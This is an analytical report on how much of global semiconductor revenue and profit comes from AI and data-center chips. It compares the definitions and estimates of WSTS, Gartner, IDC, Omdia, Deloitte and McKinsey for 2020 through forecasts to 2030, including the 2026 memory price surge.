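# AI and data-center chips as a share of semiconductor revenue and profit

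## What counts as AI chip revenue and how the share is calculated

Buyers around the world spent roughly $800 billion on semiconductor chips in 2025. A growing part of that money went on chips for artificial intelligence (AI), most of which sit in data centers. The AI revenue share is revenue from AI chips divided by total semiconductor revenue. Published figures for the same year can differ widely, mainly because analysts disagree about which chips count as AI chips.

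### Who makes what

*Chips, nodes and wafers*, an OECD paper, sorts chips into logic, memory, analog and others. Logic chips calculate, memory chips store data, and analog chips handle continuous signals such as voltages and radio waves. An AI accelerator is a logic chip specialized for AI calculations. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known examples.

Few companies both design and manufacture their chips. The big memory makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, do both, but Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm own no chip factories, so they pay a foundry to make the chips they design. The largest foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. It prints many copies of a design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is later cut into separate pieces called dies. Chip factories usually measure their output in wafers.

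An accelerator sits idle unless data reaches it quickly. Ordinary working memory, called DRAM, is too slow for the largest AI systems, so memory makers stack DRAM dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. TSMC's CoWoS ("chip-on-wafer-on-substrate") packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM in one unit. *AI chip components documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, treats advanced logic wafers, CoWoS and HBM as three separate inputs. The advanced logic in its data is made with TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes.

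This division of labor makes it easy to count the same chip twice. Suppose a designer pays a foundry $3,000 to make a processor and sells it for $20,000. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $23,000, but the $20,000 already includes the foundry's fee. The market-research firm Gartner therefore leaves manufacturing services and licence fees for chip designs out of its vendor ranking, according to CRN's *Nvidia becomes first to surpass $100B in annual semiconductor revenue*. That excludes TSMC, whose $88.9 billion of revenue in 2024 would have put it first in the ranking, as van Gerven (2025) pointed out in *Nvidia overtakes Samsung, Intel in revenue*. HBM can also be counted twice, because a memory maker can sell it to an accelerator designer, who sells it again inside the finished package.

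### The standard total

The denominator of the share usually comes from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit that chip companies founded in 1986. Members report their revenue to WSTS, which returns consolidated figures for more than 150 products. Where members don't cover a whole market segment, WSTS adds estimates for the other companies, according to its *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*. WSTS limits membership to companies that design and sell chips under their own names, which excludes pure foundries.

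WSTS's estimates of non-members' sales matter more than they used to. Its *Member Companies* list from March 2026 includes Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, but not Nvidia, AMD, Intel or Broadcom. WSTS therefore gets reports directly from the largest memory makers, but its rules require it to estimate the sales of the largest sellers of AI processors.

WSTS put the 2025 total at $795.6 billion. The product table in *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) divides this into logic ($299.5 billion), memory ($230.0 billion), analog ($86.5 billion), "micro", which covers microprocessors and related chips ($84.9 billion), and three smaller groups, which are optoelectronics, discrete components and sensors. Neither this table nor the category list in the 2018 rulebook (WSTS, 2017) has a line for AI. The rulebook sorted chips by function and by the equipment they went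 into, and one of its subcategories combined chips for notebook PCs, desktop PCs and servers.

An AI server's chips therefore fall into several categories. The accelerator counts as logic, its HBM as memory and the server's main processor as micro. Under the 2018 rules, members were to split the price of a package holding several kinds of chip between the relevant categories where possible, so a single CoWoS unit could be counted in two of them. WSTS also reports sales by end market, but the nearest label there is "Computer", a segment that grew by more than 60 percent in 2025, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026). Anyone calculating AI's share has to estimate AI chip revenue separately.

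### Five ways to draw the line

A rack of AI servers contains almost every type of chip. A study by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, found that chips, including logic, memory and analog, make up more than 95 percent of the value of a leading rack's contents, I-Connect007 reported. Definitions of AI revenue differ in which chips they count, both inside the rack and outside it.

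The narrowest definition counts only accelerators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one such dataset, which tracks the flagship AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Even this definition can be hard to apply. Gartner (2026) put 2025 sales of "AI processors" above $200 billion. In the same announcement, the chip sales of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom totaled $192.5 billion, including gaming and PC processors and wireless chips. The AI processor figure must therefore include many processors from other companies or value Nvidia's on a different basis from the company totals, but Gartner did not explain which.

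A second definition adds HBM and the networking chips that pass data between accelerators. Gartner used this definition in January 2026 when it said that AI semiconductors made up nearly a third of chip sales in 2025. The argument for including these chips is that a modern accelerator needs both to work.

Other chips in the rack are just as necessary, and a third definition counts every chip in an AI data center. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs, also needs 36 host CPUs, the general-purpose processors that direct the work, according to Creative Strategies' *The Semiconductor Gigacycle*. The rack also contains ordinary DRAM, flash memory for storage, and chips that regulate power. By August 2026 Gartner (2026) was forecasting the share of an "AI data center ecosystem", and it listed CPUs, power management, analog devices and optical links among the requirements of growing AI clusters. Gartner's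 January and August figures probably cover different sets of chips.

The fourth definition counts all data-center chips, including those in servers that run payrolls and websites. In *Semiconductor Market to Surge Past the Trillion-Dollar Threshold* (2026), IDC, another market-research firm, forecasts that these chips will bring in $477.1 billion in 2026, about 37 percent of total semiconductor revenue. A narrower segment within them, made up of CPUs, accelerators and networking chips, accounts for $281 billion, or about 22 percent, so the choice of definition changes the share by fifteen percentage points within the same forecast. TSMC's reporting category, "high-performance computing", is broader still because it also includes processors for personal computers.

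The last approach also counts AI chips in phones, PCs and cars. In May 2024 Gartner (2024) forecast $71 billion of AI chip revenue for that year, of which accelerators in servers made up only $21 billion. Cars accounted for another $7.1 billion. Gartner also expected that by the end of 2026 every PC businesses bought would be an "AI PC", meaning one with a small neural processing unit. If the whole processor counts as an AI chip, AI revenue can rise steeply even if people don't change how they use their PCs.

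### Chips nobody sells, and sales that are more than chips

Google and Amazon designed TPUs and Trainium mainly for their own data centers, and chips that are never sold are hard to count in sales statistics. McKinsey's *Hiding in plain sight* argues that standard totals miss much of the value of such "captive" chips, which it estimates at $25 billion for 2024 based on what the designers spent on development and manufacture. It estimates a further $52 billion for processors that companies such as smartphone makers design for their own products. According to McKinsey, most analysts value those processors at cost and leave out the profit that an outside supplier would have earned. With these and other adjustments, it valued the 2024 semiconductor market at $775 billion, compared with the usual $630–680 billion.

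Some captive chips still appear in revenue figures. Gartner lists Apple as the ninth-largest chip vendor, with $24.6 billion in 2025, although Apple sells its processors only inside its own devices. Google obtains TPUs through Broadcom, which helps design them and books revenue when it supplies them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) notes that Broadcom also planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as the AI company Anthropic, in which case the same chip would count as captive or sold depending on who bought it.

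Nvidia poses the opposite problem because its revenue includes much besides chips. Its quarterly revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 adds up to $215.9 billion, while Gartner credited it with $125.7 billion of chip sales for calendar 2025. The one-month offset between the two years explains perhaps $10 billion of the gap. Nvidia's figure also includes complete systems, software and services, as CRN explained. According to McKinsey, analysts also commonly deduct something for the software that comes with a GPU and credit the profit on HBM to the memory makers. McKinsey instead assigns the full value of the CoWoS package to the accelerator's designer. A share calculated this way counts the HBM twice unless the same HBM is subtracted from the memory makers' revenue.

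Gartner estimates Nvidia's share of the chip market at 16 percent, based on Nvidia's chip sales and total chip sales. Dividing Nvidia's reported revenue by Gartner's total for all chips would give 27 percent, but that revenue includes more than chip sales.

Research firms that try to exclude systems also arrive at different figures. Gartner first put Nvidia's 2024 chip sales at about $46 billion, then raised the figure to $76.7 billion two months later, which Clarke, in *Gartner upgrades Nvidia, drops Infineon*, called a "massive re-write of history". TechInsights' *McClean Report March 2025* (2025) gave $115.6 billion for the same year. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is more than a tenth of all chip sales in 2024.

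### Working out the share

The formula itself is short:

AI revenue share = AI chip revenue ÷ total semiconductor revenue

Dividing an illustrative $250 billion of 2025 AI chip revenue by the various published totals for semiconductor revenue shows how much the denominator matters. The earliest totals came from Gartner in January 2026 and from SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026), which used WSTS data before the final revision. Gartner (2026) had raised its estimate by April and raised it again in August.

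| Source of the 2025 total | Published | Total ($ billion) | Share if AI revenue is $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | February 2026 | 791.7 | 31.6% |
| Gartner | January 2026 | 793.4 | 31.5% |
| WSTS | March 2026 | 795.6 | 31.4% |
| Gartner | April 2026 | 805.3 | 31.0% |
| Gartner | August 2026 | 809.0 | 30.9% |
| IDC | April 2026 | 842.8 | 29.7% |

The whole spread is just under two percentage points and comes mostly from non-memory revenue. All three organizations put memory at $220–230 billion, but outside memory IDC has about $617 billion, Gartner $589 billion and WSTS $566 billion. Including captive chips would change the share by a similar amount. Adding McKinsey's $25 billion for them to both the numerator and the denominator, with Gartner's January total, raises the share from 31.5 to 33.6 percent. Both effects are much smaller than the fifteen-point gap between IDC's two data-center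 figures, so the first thing to check about any published share is which chips it includes.

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and AI chips are, in Deloitte's words, "high in value but low in volume". Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* gives about 1.05 trillion chips sold in 2025 at an average price of $0.74, while an accelerator costs thousands of dollars or more. A change in price alone can therefore shift AI's share of revenue substantially. If the price of every AI chip in the example doubled and nothing else changed, AI revenue would be $500 billion out of $1,043 billion, and the share would rise from 31.5 to 48 percent. Higher prices for phone and car chips would lower the share. Neither price change would affect the capacity share, which is the fraction of wafers, memory or packaging that AI chips use.

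### Share of profit

AI's profit share is AI chip profit divided by the whole industry's profit, and it will usually be higher than AI's revenue share. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells. The investor Tunguz noted in 2026 that Nvidia keeps 75 percent of its revenue as gross profit. If all $250 billion of AI revenue in the example earned that margin, and the remaining $543 billion earned 45 percent (a figure chosen only for illustration), AI would account for 43 percent of the industry's gross profit but less than a third of its revenue.

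The profit calculation can include foundries without double counting. In the earlier example, the designer's gross profit is what remains of the $20,000 after it pays the foundry, and the foundry's is what remains of its $3,000 fee after its own costs, so the two do not overlap. However, WSTS collects data on revenue but not profit, so the main source is company accounts, which seldom separate profit on AI chips from profit on everything else a company sells.

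## From 2020 to 2025: AI rises to about a third of chip revenue

Public estimates of AI chip sales rarely go back to 2020. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for every other designer. For earlier years, the best guide is Nvidia's data-center revenue, which includes accelerators, the networking equipment that links them, and complete systems.

### Before and after ChatGPT

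Data centers supplied 27.3 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2020 and about 40 percent in each of the next two years, according to AIMultiple, a technology research site. Nvidia (2023) reported total revenue of $26.9 billion for the year to January 2022, so data centers brought in about $10.6 billion. Data-center revenue was $15.0 billion the following year, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA releases fourth quarter and fiscal year 2023 financial results*.

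In 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, Nvidia's data-center revenue was equivalent to about 2.5 percent of the chip industry's revenue. Channel Dive reports that industry revenue fell 11 percent in 2023, to less than $550 billion, which implies roughly $600 billion for 2022.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but its effect took some months to reach chip sales. In the quarter that ended in January 2023, Nvidia's data-center revenue fell by 6 percent from the previous quarter, to $3.6 billion. For the same quarter a year later, Nvidia (2024) reported $18.4 billion, five times as much. Data-center revenue for that full fiscal year rose to about $47.6 billion, then to $115.2 billion the next year (Nvidia, 2025) and $193.7 billion the year after (Nvidia, 2026).

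The table compares this revenue with all chip sales. It also includes Gartner's narrower count of Nvidia's chip sales for 2023 and 2024, which comes from Evertiq's *Semiconductor industry grows 21% in 2024; Nvidia takes lead* (2025). Nvidia's data-center figure for each year runs to the following January.

| Year | All chip sales ($ billion) | Nvidia data-center revenue ($ billion) | As % of all chip sales | Nvidia chip sales, Gartner's count ($ billion) | As % of all chip sales |
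|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 600 | 15.0 | 2.5 | – | – |
| 2023 | 542.1 | 47.6 | 8.8 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| 2024 | 655.9 | 115.2 | 17.6 | 76.7 | 11.7 |
| 2025 | 793.4 | 193.7 | 24.4 | 125.7 | 15.8 |

On both measures, Nvidia's share of the industry multiplied within two or three years. But neither percentage is AI's share of chip revenue, because Gartner's count includes Nvidia's gaming chips and both measures omit other companies' accelerators.

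Weak sales of other chips also raised AI's share. McKinsey's *Silicon squeeze* found that by November 2024 industry sales were about 10 percent above their May 2022 peak, but without Nvidia they were about 10 percent below it. The research firm Futurum attributed roughly 90 percent of the ten largest vendors' growth in 2024 to Nvidia and the three big memory makers. Much of the memory growth was a rebound from the 2023 slump, so AI doesn't account for all of it. Futurum estimated that revenue outside the top ten fell by 13 percent, while Gartner's ranking shows it almost flat.

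### What forecasters expected in 2024

In May 2024, when the boom was well under way, a Gartner forecast put AI chip revenue at $53.7 billion in 2023, $71.3 billion in 2024 and $92.0 billion in 2025. Those figures equal 10 percent of the total chip revenue Gartner later reported for 2023, 11 percent for 2024 and just under 12 percent for 2025. Gartner expected AI chip revenue to grow fastest in 2024 and more slowly afterwards.

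Omdia, another research firm, counted only AI chips for data centers in its August 2024 forecast, reported in EP&T Magazine's *AI data centre chip demand to reach $151B in 2029* (2024). It estimated that sales had grown from just under $10 billion in 2022, less than 2 percent of chip revenue, to $78 billion in 2024. It expected $151 billion in 2029, with growth slowing sharply after 2026. Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell argued that the largest AI models had stopped growing in 2021 and that newer models of similar size needed less computing.

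A year later Omdia raised its 2024 figure to $123 billion and forecast $207 billion for 2025, well above what it had previously expected for 2029. Both forecasts come from Omdia's work on data-center AI processors, so most of the change was probably forecasting error rather than a new definition. Omdia again predicted a slowdown, with sales reaching only $286 billion by 2030.

Deloitte had predicted that generative AI chips would bring in more than $50 billion in 2024. Its outlook for 2025 called that prediction "much too conservative" and put the likely 2024 figure above $125 billion.

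### Was the 2024 share 11 percent or 20 percent?

Gartner's May 2024 forecast implies a share of 11 percent for that year, while Creative Strategies put it at roughly 20 percent. Deloitte had earlier given the same 20 percent figure, but the two estimates may have a common origin. Creative Strategies published its figure in December 2025 without a calculation, and both firms gave the same estimate of AI's share of wafers. Deloitte also uses a broad definition that includes memory, CPUs, communications chips and power chips.

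Nvidia's accounts are a better test of the 11 percent figure, which was too low even on a narrow definition. Gartner had forecast about $71 billion of revenue from all companies' AI chips, including those in PCs and cars. Nvidia's data-center revenue alone was $115.2 billion. Gartner, using a narrower count, put Nvidia's chip sales at $76.7 billion. If data centers accounted for 88 percent of those sales, as they did of Nvidia's total revenue that year, they bought about $68 billion of its chips. That would leave less than $4 billion of Gartner's forecast for AMD, Google, Amazon and everyone else.

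Counting rules explain part of the miss. Gartner's preliminary count of Nvidia's chip sales, published by Semiconductor Digest, was $46.0 billion. Applying the same 88 percent to that count gives about $41 billion of data-center chips, compared with $68 billion on the final count. The preliminary figure for Nvidia alone is roughly twice the $21 billion that Gartner forecast in May 2024 for server accelerators from all vendors combined. The revision then added $27 billion without any change in what Nvidia had sold. This split is rough, because some of those chips handle networking and Gartner may have used different rules for its forecast and its ranking, but forecasting error and counting rules both look large. Gartner also had reason to expect higher sales, since Nvidia had reported $18.4 billion of data-center revenue for a single quarter three months before that forecast.

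Gartner (2025) later put 2024 sales of "AI processing semiconductors" at $138.8 billion, or 21 percent of its total for all chips. That nearly removes the conflict with Creative Strategies, although the two figures probably cover different chips. The same table lists AI server sales of $140.1 billion. A server costs much more than the processors inside it, so some of the $138.8 billion probably came from processors in PCs, phones and cars. In May 2024 Gartner had expected about $50 billion of AI chip revenue outside server accelerators. Subtracting that leaves about $89 billion for servers, which fits Creative Strategies' figure of "under $100 billion" for accelerators.

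The broadest definition gives a much higher share. Yole Group's *Data Center Semiconductor Trends 2025* estimates that data-center chips of all kinds brought in $209 billion in 2024, including $100 billion from GPUs. The table divides each estimate by the same total, $655.9 billion.

| Source | What it counts | Published | 2024 revenue ($ billion) | Share of all chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
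| Gartner | AI chips in all devices | May 2024 | 71.3 | 11% |
| EP&T Magazine, for Omdia | Data-center AI chips | August 2024 | 78 | 12% |
| Deloitte | Chips for generative AI | Early 2025 | over 125 | over 19% |
| Omdia | Data-center AI processors | August 2025 | 123 | 19% |
| Gartner | AI processors | September 2025 | 138.8 | 21% |
| Yole Group | All data-center chips | 2025 | 209 | 32% |

The two estimates from 2024 are outdated. Later estimates for AI chips range from 19 to 21 percent, and Yole Group's figure is higher because it also covers ordinary servers. The agreement around 20 percent is partly a coincidence, since Deloitte counts memory and power chips that Omdia leaves out.

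### The outcome for 2025

In January 2026 Gartner reported that AI processors had brought in more than $200 billion in 2025, over twice what it had forecast for all AI chips 20 months earlier. Its figures allow a step-by-step calculation of the AI revenue share:

- AI processors alone: $200 billion ÷ $793 billion = 25 percent.
- With HBM, which brought in more than $30 billion: $230 billion ÷ $793 billion = 29 percent.
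- With networking chips: "nearly one-third", or about $255–260 billion.

Networking chips probably account for most of the last step. The rest may come from rounding, because "more than $200 billion" could well mean $209 billion, which Gartner forecast in September 2025. The heise online article *Chip market grew by over 20 percent in 2025* drew on the same Gartner results and reported that AI accounted for "around a quarter" of chip revenue.

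"Nearly one-third" may be too high for AI data centers alone. If $50 billion of the processor revenue again came from PCs, phones and cars, removing it would lower the share to about 26 percent. And if Gartner included HBM in the value of accelerators, it may have counted that memory twice. But Omdia's forecast supports a higher share, since it put data-center processors at $207 billion without including any phones or cars. The evidence supports a range from about a quarter to a third.

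Gartner also forecast in January 2026 that AI would exceed 50 percent of chip revenue by 2029. For that to happen, AI revenue must overtake all other chip revenue, which was about $535 billion in 2025. If other revenue stayed flat, AI revenue would need to grow by about 20 percent a year for four years. If other revenue grew by 6 percent a year, the rate McKinsey gives for the whole industry between 2019 and 2023, AI revenue would need to grow by about 27 percent a year. Both rates are far below the roughly 50 percent growth in AI processors in Gartner's figures for 2025, so the forecast allowed for a marked slowdown.

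### Profit rose faster than revenue

Nvidia's operating profit, which is revenue minus the costs of production, research and administration, grew thirteenfold, from $10.0 billion in the year to January 2022 to $130.4 billion in the year to January 2026. Revenue grew eightfold over the same period, so operating profit rose from 37 percent of revenue to 60 percent. Because data centers supplied 90 percent of Nvidia's revenue by the end of the period, its operating profit roughly measures the profit it makes on AI hardware.

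Other chip designers earned far less profit per dollar of revenue than Nvidia. Infosys' *Semiconductor Industry Outlook 2026* adds up the accounts of about 50 companies for the four quarters ending in the third quarter of 2025. Chip designers, a group that includes Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Qualcomm, had revenue of $373 billion and net income of $132 billion. Nvidia reported a total of $187 billion of revenue and $99 billion of net income for the matching quarters, or half of the group's revenue and three-quarters of its profit. Nvidia's net income was 53 percent of its revenue, against about 18 percent for the other designers combined. The gap between AI and non-AI chips may be wider, because the other designers include Broadcom and AMD, which also profit from AI.

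Some of the money reached Nvidia's suppliers. Infosys found that the net income of foundries, which include TSMC, grew by 46 percent in 2025. The combined net income of SK Hynix and Micron rose from $8.3 billion to $33.5 billion, which Infosys attributes to demand for HBM and other data-center memory. Both companies also sell memory for phones and PCs, so AI accounts for only part of that gain. Packaging companies mostly had flat or slightly higher profits, because the cost of expanding for AI work absorbed much of the extra revenue.

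McKinsey's *Silicon squeeze* measured how concentrated economic profit had become across about 300 companies. Economic profit is operating profit after tax minus a charge for invested capital. In 2024 the top 5 percent of companies earned $147 billion or $159 billion (the report gives both figures), the middle 90 percent earned about $5 billion in total, and the bottom 5 percent lost $37 billion. Either figure for the top 5 percent exceeds the total for all the companies, because losses at the bottom cancel part of the gains. McKinsey names Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom and the equipment maker ASML as the leaders, and Design & Reuse's *Top 5% Companies Sweep Profits in Global AI Semiconductor Industry* (2025) adds SK Hynix.

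These leaders all supply the AI boom, but TSMC also makes phone processors and ASML's machines are used for every kind of advanced chip, so McKinsey's figures measure how concentrated profits are, not AI's share of them. Together with Nvidia's margins, those figures still make it very likely that AI took a larger share of the industry's profit than of its revenue in both 2024 and 2025. Part of the reason is unrelated to AI, since the middle 90 percent had earned $33.5 billion in 2022, when pandemic shortages kept chip prices high, and most of that profit disappeared once the shortages ended.

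## 2026: the memory price surge and the forecasts to 2030

In December 2025 WSTS expected buyers to spend $975 billion on chips in 2026. By December 2026 it had raised that figure to $1.803 trillion. Memory accounts for 88 percent of the increase, mostly because memory makers raised their prices. AI demand caused much of that price rise, but the rise lowered AI's share of chip revenue under narrow definitions, which exclude most memory revenue.

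### How the 2026 total nearly doubled

The table compares WSTS's forecasts with the 2025 result, in billions of dollars. The oldest forecast comes from WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025), the June figures from its spring update, and the latest from EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

| | Memory | Logic | Everything else | Total |
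|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 result | 230.0 | 299.5 | 266.1 | 795.6 |
| 2026, forecast in December 2025 | 294.8 | 390.9 | 289.8 | 975.5 |
| 2026, forecast in June 2026 | 803.9 | 411.4 | 295.9 | 1,511.2 |
| 2026, forecast in December 2026 | 1,023.3 | 464.5 | 315.4 | 1,803.2 |

Other forecasts also lagged behind the market's growth. As late as September, *AI sends the semiconductor market toward US$1.6T* (Tsai, 2026) forecast 109 percent growth for the year, while WSTS's December total implies 127 percent. *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that WSTS named demand for HBM in AI accelerators and data centers as a major driver.

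Logic, the category that includes accelerators, grew by 55 percent. Memory grew so much faster that logic's share of all chip sales still fell, from 38 percent in 2025 to 26 percent.

Much of the 2026 total consists of actual sales. First-half sales were $702 billion, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026), and WSTS had results for three quarters when it made its December forecast. Its 2027 forecast of $2.599 trillion, including more than $1.5 trillion for memory, is much less certain. WSTS's previous year-ahead forecast was $828 billion too low.

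### Price and volume

In April 2026 Gartner forecast that prices for the year would rise by 125 percent for DRAM and by 234 percent for NAND flash, the memory used for storage. It expected memory revenue to grow from $216 billion to $633 billion. IDC's figures imply that DRAM made up about two-thirds of memory revenue in 2025 and flash about one-third, which allows a rough calculation of what the 2025 volumes would cost at 2026 prices:

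- DRAM: $144 billion × 2.25 = $324 billion.
- NAND flash: $72 billion × 3.34 = $241 billion.

Customers would therefore pay $565 billion for the same amount of memory that cost them $216 billion a year earlier. Higher prices account for $349 billion of the $417 billion in growth, or more than four-fifths. The remaining $68 billion corresponds to about 12 percent more volume. Some of the price effect may reflect a change in what customers bought, since average prices rise when buyers switch to HBM, which costs several times as much per bit to make as ordinary DRAM.

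Prices then rose faster than Gartner had expected. By August Gartner was forecasting that DRAM revenue would grow by 247 percent and flash revenue by 372 percent, and it had raised its memory revenue forecast by $204 billion. Memory makers can't expand output much in four months, so nearly all of the $204 billion probably reflects higher prices.

### Why AI's share fell while AI sales grew

Gartner estimated that AI accounted for nearly a third of chip revenue in 2025, or about $260 billion. In April it forecast that AI would account for about 30 percent of 2026 revenue, or $396 billion of $1,320 billion. On these figures, AI sales would grow by about half in 2026, but revenue from other chips would grow faster.

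| | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026, April forecast ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 260 | 396 | 52% |
| All other chips | 545 | 924 | 69% |
| Total | 805 | 1,320 | 64% |
| AI share | 32% | 30% | |

If revenue from other chips had stayed at $545 billion, the same AI sales would have made up 42 percent of the total.

Memory accounts for most of the growth expected outside AI in 2026. Gartner expected revenue from all non-memory chips, including AI processors, to grow by $98 billion that year. Revenue outside AI was expected to grow by $379 billion, so at least $281 billion of that would have to come from memory, unless sales of AI processors fell.

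Some of this memory goes into phones, PCs and cars. Suppose a phone contained $50 of DRAM in 2025. After a 125 percent price increase, the phone maker pays $112.50 for the same chips. The extra $62.50 counts as non-AI revenue, although the price rose because AI companies were competing for the same supply. Other memory goes into AI servers as ordinary DRAM and flash, which narrow definitions of AI revenue also leave out.

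In its April forecast, IDC expected $477 billion of data-center chip revenue in 2026. Its other figures imply that about $287 billion of this was for chips other than memory, which leaves about $190 billion for data-center memory, out of $595 billion for all memory. About two-thirds of memory revenue would then come from outside data centers and be excluded by any definition based on data centers.

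Expensive memory also has a weaker, opposite effect, raising AI's share by reducing sales of other chips, such as phone processors. IDC expected revenue from phone chips, apparently excluding memory, to fall to $89.8 billion in 2026 because phone makers had to make trade-offs elsewhere to cover the cost of memory. Gartner expected memory prices to "destroy, or at least delay" demand outside AI into 2028. These losses were small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that higher prices added to memory revenue.

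### Estimates for 2026

Gartner's August forecast put the "AI data center ecosystem" at 36.5 percent of $1,555 billion in semiconductor revenue, or about $568 billion. That is $172 billion more than its April figure for AI semiconductors. Over the same four months, Gartner raised its forecast for all non-memory chips by only $31 billion. Unless it also sharply cut its forecast for phone, PC and car chips, most of the difference must be memory. HBM alone is unlikely to account for it, since Gartner put HBM revenue at just over $30 billion for 2025. The August category therefore very probably includes ordinary server memory that the April category left out, so the April and August percentages don't show AI's share rising during 2026.

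Deloitte gives a much higher share, "roughly half", or $500 billion out of $975 billion. An endnote explains that Deloitte first estimated AI chip revenue at $300 billion. WSTS then raised its 2026 forecast by $175 billion, and Deloitte attributed the whole increase to AI demand, which brought its estimate to about $500 billion. The original $300 billion would have been 31 percent of the same total.

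AI demand may well have caused most of that upgrade, but the added revenue didn't necessarily come from AI chips. Deloitte's outlook put 2026 memory revenue at about $200 billion, citing a WSTS release from before the upgrade, while the new WSTS total included $295 billion of memory. More than half of the $175 billion was therefore probably memory, which phone and PC makers also buy. Deloitte's method also fails for later upgrades. Crediting AI with the further $828 billion that WSTS added by December 2026 would give AI $1.33 trillion, or 74 percent of all chip revenue.

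The last column of the next table divides each estimate by WSTS's December total.

| Source | What it counts | 2026 revenue ($ billion) | Share of the total used at the time | Share of $1,803 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, first estimate | AI chips | 300 | 31% | 17% |
| Gartner, April | AI semiconductors | 396 | 30% | 22% |
| IDC, April | All data-center chips | 477 | 37% | 26% |
| Deloitte, published estimate | Generative AI chips | 500 | 51% | 28% |
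| Gartner, August | AI data center ecosystem | 568 | 36.5% | 31% |

This column is probably too low, because AI revenue has also outgrown the older forecasts. A rough correction for the narrow definition is Gartner's $396 billion plus the whole $53 billion by which WSTS raised its logic forecast between June and December. That gives $449 billion, or 25 percent, and higher HBM revenue would raise it somewhat. On the broad definition, the share is probably still between 30 and 40 percent.

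Nvidia's accounts also suggest that the narrow share has fallen. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. WSTS's total implies chip sales of about $550 billion a quarter in the second half of 2026, so Nvidia's data-center revenue was equivalent to about 20 percent of chip sales, down from 24 percent in 2025.

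### Forecasts to 2030

Most forecasters expect AI or data centers to account for about half of chip revenue by 2030, although they count different chips. In August, Gartner forecast more than 53 percent for the AI data center ecosystem, having earlier predicted 50 percent for 2029. IDC expects data-center chips to bring in $843 billion out of $1.75 trillion, or 48 percent. TSMC has forecast a $1.5 trillion market, with AI and high-performance computing making up 55 percent, or $825 billion. TSMC's category is the broadest because it includes PC processors.

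AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has forecast a $1 trillion market by 2030. Deloitte says the forecast covers data-center AI accelerators, but the Reuters headline it cites refers to data-center chips in general. AMD sells these chips, so it has an interest in a large estimate.

The market totals behind these forecasts are already out of date. WSTS's figure for 2026 is higher than both IDC's and TSMC's for 2030. In July, *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030* (Huang, 2026) treated $2 trillion as a milestone for the end of the decade, but WSTS now expects the market to pass it in 2027. A forecast share can still turn out right when the total is wrong, but a dollar forecast can no longer be reliably converted into a share. For example, AMD's $1 trillion would be two-thirds of TSMC's 2030 market but only 38 percent of WSTS's 2027 market.

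For AI to reach the 53 percent share that Gartner forecasts, its revenue must nearly double relative to all other chip revenue between 2026 and 2030. If other revenue stays flat, AI revenue has to grow by about 18 percent a year, which is slow by recent standards. But processors alone are unlikely to raise AI's share above half. WSTS expects logic revenue of nearly $700 billion in 2027, or about 27 percent of the total, and that includes every phone processor as well as every accelerator. A majority share would require a definition of AI revenue that includes a lot of memory, a steep fall in memory prices outside AI, or some of both.

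Cheaper memory could raise AI's share of semiconductor revenue. In Gartner's August forecast, revenue outside the AI ecosystem is about $988 billion in 2026. If that fell by a third and AI revenue stayed the same, AI's share would rise from 36.5 to 46 percent. AI companies would also pay less for memory, though, which would reduce the effect. IDC expects memory prices to fall by 2030 but stay above their level before the AI boom.

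### Could demand fall short?

Deloitte considered demand for 2026 secure, because customers had already ordered the chips and data centers were under construction. It was less sure of 2027 and 2028, and gave four reasons:

- Data-center owners may earn too little from AI, or earn it too late, and cancel or postpone projects.
- AI data centers may need another 92 gigawatts of power by 2027, which the grid may not be able to supply. Makers of gas turbines, the main alternative, have sold out.
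- A breakthrough in the efficiency of chips or AI models could mean that customers need fewer or cheaper chips.
- Competitors could offer AI chips at lower prices.

Deloitte also noted that chip companies invest in AI startups that then buy their products, so some of the demand depends on the chip companies' own money.

Orders and contracts since then suggest that demand will last beyond 2026. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Its production costs were about $29 billion in its latest quarter, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate. Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that long-term agreements with 14 large cloud companies cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix expects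 the memory shortage to last through 2030.

These commitments only partly address Deloitte's concerns. Nvidia has promised to pay its suppliers, which shows how much it expects to sell but would add to its losses if customers cut back. The cloud companies' agreements with SK Hynix are stronger evidence because the buyers themselves have committed, but an agreement on volume protects revenue only if it also fixes the price. Neither set of commitments resolves the electricity shortage or makes AI services profitable. The case for continued growth is therefore fairly strong for 2027 and weaker for 2028, and for 2030 it rests mostly on extrapolation.

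### Memory makers overtake Nvidia in profit

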